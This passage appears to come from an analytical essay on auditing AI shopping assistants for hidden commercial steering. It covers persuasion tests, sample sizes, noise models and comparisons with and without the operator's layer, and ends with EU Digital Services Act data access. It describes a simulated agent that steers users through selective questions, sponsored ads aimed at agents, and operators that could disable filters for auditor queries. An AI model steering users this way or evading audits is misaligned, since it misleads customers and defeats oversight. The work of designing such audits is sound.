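Finding many decision makers with the same preferences is less of a problem with an assistant, because every new conversation can start from the same model. The auditor can also invent the users. If S is a phone charger, it can write requests from people whose phones the charger fits and from people whose phones it doesn't, and check the fit on the hardware. The auditor then knows the state before the assistant answers, even for users who get R. On a marketplace open to outside sellers, the auditor could also list its own products, with properties it has measured.

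The fact must be one the assistant can't work out by itself. If the model learned in training which phones the charger fits, the operator's filter makes no difference. Using a newly released product avoids this problem.

The auditor doesn't have to match the real mix of users, because the test uses the rate of each recommendation within each state. Suppose 500 of the auditor's 1,000 users are suitable. Under the operator's best scheme, the assistant recommends S to all 500 and to about 214 of the others, so 70% of the S recommendations go to suitable users. Reweighting the two groups to match the real share of suitable users, 30%, lowers this figure to 50%. The auditor still has to find out the real share, and the operator may be the only one who knows it.

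### What an assistant makes harder

Assistants often recommend different products when asked the same question again. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 product questions, three times each. Of all the products that ChatGPT named in two answers to the same question, only 18% on average appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated different names for the same product as different products.

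The theory allows for random choices only if they come from different signals. The assistant receives a different signal if a repeated search returns different pages, but if it samples different words after reading the same pages, the change is noise. The recommendations alone don't show which happened. The ChatGPT API lists the pages that the search returned, about 37 per answer, of which the answer cited about 3. An auditor could use this list to check whether the recommendation changes when the pages stay the same, but only for the API, which draws on different sources from the consumer version.

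Another difficulty is that an operator can change the model, the prompt or the filter at any time, and the logged-out version of ChatGPT doesn't show which model is answering. Collecting the data quickly reduces the risk of a change partway through. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for example, ran all 351 of their Google searches within two days.

They also controlled for personalisation on ChatGPT and Gemini by starting each request in a new browser profile, logged out and with no history. This keeps conditions constant, but a customer with an account and a purchase history may get different recommendations. An operator could also switch off its filter for requests it recognised as the auditor's.

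Finally, assistants often answer without making a single choice. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products and Gemini in 7%, and both usually sorted products into categories. An auditor can get a clear choice by asking "S or R?", which also fixes the menu. But real customers often ask more open questions, and the operator may treat those differently.

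### An audit of the shopping assistant

The following design is an illustration using the numbers of the running example.

1. The auditor establishes the prior of 0.3 and the utilities of 0.5 and -0.5, for instance from sales records, prices and the cost of returns.
2. It writes 1,000 different user descriptions, 300 of people whom S fits and 700 of people whom it doesn't.
3. It sends each description in a new session, in random order, and asks the assistant to choose between S and R.
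4. It repeats this with the same users and a different shortlist, S and Q. Q is a safe product like R but slightly better, worth 0.1 to everyone, so the assistant should recommend S only if the probability of a fit is at least 0.6.
5. It records which product each answer recommends and checks a sample by hand, since Maier and colleagues found how badly an automatic count can go wrong.
6. It calculates the revealed posteriors, checks NIAS on each list, and runs the linear program on both lists together.

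Three operators would leave these records:

| What the operator does | S recommended over R | S recommended over Q |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the best scheme for each list | 300 suitable, 300 unsuitable | 300 suitable, 200 unsuitable |
| Uses the scheme designed for S and R on both lists | 300 suitable, 300 unsuitable | Nobody |
| Reveals whether S fits | 300 suitable, 0 unsuitable | 300 suitable, 0 unsuitable |

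The second list separates the operators more clearly than the first. An operator whose filter holds the assistant's belief at 0.5 sells no S against a rival that requires 0.6, while one that gives full information sells as much S as before. All three records still pass the general test. The second passes because the linear program allows for an operator that likes selling Q at least as much as S. An auditor who knows that only S pays a commission could rule this out and conclude that the operator doesn't adapt its filter to the shortlist.

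### How much error to allow

The numbers in the table are averages. Under the best scheme for S and R, the number of unsuitable users who get S varies around 300, and the record fails NIAS whenever that number exceeds 300. A test with no tolerance would therefore fail an optimal persuader in nearly half of all audits.

An observer who has to rely on ordinary traffic faces a larger sampling error. With 600 recommendations of S, the standard error of the revealed posterior is

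√(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.02.

The observer needs about 780 recommendations of S, or 1,300 queries, to have an 80% chance of telling a posterior of 0.50 from one of 0.55 at the 5% significance level. The auditor in our example would need only about 440 queries because it chose the number of suitable users itself. The standard error in its audit is about 0.011, so it could reasonably declare a failure of NIAS only if at least 322 unsuitable users got S. That would happen by chance in about 5% of audits of an optimal persuader.

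These figures require 1,000 different users. If the auditor wrote only 100 descriptions and sent each one ten times, and the filter treated each description the same way every time, the 900 repeat queries would add nothing and the standard error would be about 0.035.

NBPS is even more sensitive to mistakes, because a record on the menu {S, R} fails if even one suitable user gets R. If the assistant accidentally recommended R to 1% of suitable users, about 95% of audits with 300 suitable users would reject persuasion, whatever the operator was doing. Collecting more data makes this worse, since every additional suitable user is another chance for a mistake.

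The auditor can solve part of the problem by allowing for mistakes with up to 5% of suitable users. Among 300 users, the auditor should then expect up to 15 mistakes and might reject the record at 23 or more. If the true rate were 5%, chance would produce 23 or more mistakes about 3% of the time. The compatibility check, which sends about 90 of the 300 to R, would still fail clearly.

But a fixed allowance treats all mistakes alike, although a chooser is more likely to slip when two options are almost equally good. The logit errors used in laboratory studies allow for this. In the shopping case, the probability that the assistant recommends S at a belief of p would be

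1 / (1 + e^(−(p − 0.5)/β)),

where β measures the amount of noise. If β is 0.05, the assistant recommends S almost always when it is certain of a fit, 88% of the time at a belief of 0.6, and only half the time at 0.5.

This changes the operator's best scheme. If the operator kept the assistant's belief at 0.5, as in the original solution, it would sell S to only 30 users in 100. The best scheme now raises the belief to about 0.62 for 48 users in 100, and 44 of them get S. In an audit with 300 suitable users, about 24 would get R by mistake, so even a test with a 5% allowance would reject this optimal persuader more often than not.

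The auditor therefore has to work out the best scheme for a noisy assistant rather than just add a tolerance to the original test. Mensch's short list of corner beliefs is no longer enough, because the operator's payoff now curves between the corners.

Researchers have already fitted choice models with logit errors to language models' decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave patient descriptions to models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model how likely a certain illness was, and separately asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals that made the model's decisions most probable. As a check, they counted how often the model chose the best action given its stated belief and the estimated penalties.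 They describe the models' consistency as substantial but imperfect.

Their method determines only the ratios between costs, because doubling all the costs and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. An auditor who takes the assistant's utility as known can estimate β. An auditor with access to the same model could do this before the audit by asking for the model's beliefs, as Yamin and colleagues did. But if the assumed utility is wrong, the auditor may mistake the resulting errors for noise.

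An error allowance accepts data that narrowly violate NIAS. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* instead adds a margin to NIAS to exclude constant utilities, which makes the condition stricter. If an auditor applied that margin with the assistant's utility fixed, it would reject the operator's best scheme, which satisfies NIAS with no slack.

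### The same queries without the operator's layer

In a much simpler audit, the auditor sends the same requests to two versions of the assistant, one with the operator's retrieval, ranking and system prompt, and one with a neutral replacement. If the first version recommends S to 60% of users and the second to 30%, about 40 queries per version are enough to detect the difference. If the assistant answers consistently and the auditor tests both versions with the same people, 25 people are enough.

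| What the auditor wants to distinguish | Design | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior of 0.50 or 0.55 after S | Ordinary traffic | About 1,300 |
| Posterior of 0.50 or 0.55 after S | Auditor chooses the users | About 440 |
| S recommended to 60% or 30% of users | Different users in each version | About 80 |
| S recommended to 60% or 30% of users | Same users in both versions | About 50 |

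All four figures are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

The comparison requires no utility function or assumptions about the assistant's beliefs. It also detects instructions and ranking, which the persuasion test can miss or misidentify. Salvi and colleagues used this design to compare book-shopping chats with and without an instruction to persuade.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies a simulated shopping agent that steers only through its questions, leaving the documents and the recommender's instructions unchanged. The agent asks about a feature on which the sponsored product does well, the user answers truthfully, and a recommender that doesn't know about the sponsorship relies on the answer. The recommender may then choose a worse product for the user because the agent didn't ask about the feature the user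 cares about most. The test includes cases in which the sponsored product is the best one, so a higher rate of sponsored recommendations doesn't automatically count as harm.

An audit based on single questions would miss this kind of steering. That gap could matter in practice, since Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT asked the user a clarifying question in 82% of its product recommendations, and Gemini in 94%.

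The result depends heavily on what the auditor substitutes for the operator's retrieval step. If the auditor just removes the step, the uninformed assistant recommends R to everyone. An honest operator with a perfect check would then seem to have raised recommendations of S from 0% to 30%. A fairer comparison would give the assistant all the relevant documents, but the auditor and the operator may disagree about which ones are relevant.

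A difference between the versions shows that the operator's layer influences recommendations, but not that the operator chose the best scheme or intended the effect. If the auditor also knows which users S suits, it can at least check whether the additional recommendations went to them.

The main obstacle is access, because an outsider would need the same model without the operator's layer, and the API version may not behave like the deployed one. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing these systems is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. The operator has all of these and could run the comparison itself, so a regulator might do better to require the operator to run it than to attempt it from outside.

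### What auditors have done so far

The published audits measure what assistants recommend and which sources they show, but they don't collect the data that Mensch's test needs. The questions in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit came from real users and had a median length of eight words. Questions this short contain little information about the person asking, so there is no state to compare the answer with.

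*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) tracked Google's summaries for 40 days. Of 7,583 results pages with a summary, 164 also carried a sponsored search advertisement, and none had one inside the summary. The queries were mostly informational or about trending topics, so this is weak evidence about shopping advice. Counting visible advertisements also can't show whether commercial interests influenced the text.

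*Ads for Agents* (2026) measures advertisements already in use that AI agents receive from outside tools, along with their labels and links. The paper notes that in earlier studies of commercial influence on models, the researchers wrote the advertisements and prompts themselves. Those studies show that models can be steered, but not how often operators do it. The paper also cites evidence that agents are less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored", which gives a seller a reason to leave the label out.

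User complaints are a poor substitute for an audit because people rarely notice the steering. In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026), 80% of 150 participants flagged none of the manipulative messages.

Nobody appears to have published a test of NBPS on a language model's choices. Jain and Krishnamurthy came closest, testing NIAS and NIAC with utilities fitted to the data. There is little comparable work on people either. Mensch notes that laboratory experiments on persuasion have mostly tested senders whose preferences the experimenter already knew.

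### Legal rights of access

The European Union's Digital Services Act may give outside researchers a way to get better data. The Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

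*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains what researchers will then be able to ask for. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by the authorities can request data for studies of systemic risks and of the company's measures against them. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its advertisements.

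Public data would help an auditor collect recommendations, but only internal data could show what the operator's filter removed. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) confirms that vetted researchers can obtain internal data. The data they request must be limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to the purpose of the research, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. An auditor would also have to present commercial steering as a systemic risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the Act's systemic risks include risks to consumers who buy online.

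The process is still new. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes one of the first requests, about how Google's summaries affect news sites. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in a pilot programme for the rules, reports that significant practical barriers remain.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. The rules don't cover a shop's own assistant, even one that runs on the same model as ChatGPT, unless it belongs to a service large enough to be designated.

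If researchers obtained logs of the retrieved documents, system prompts and recommendations, they could look for slanted filtering directly and would have much less need to infer it from the assistant's choices.
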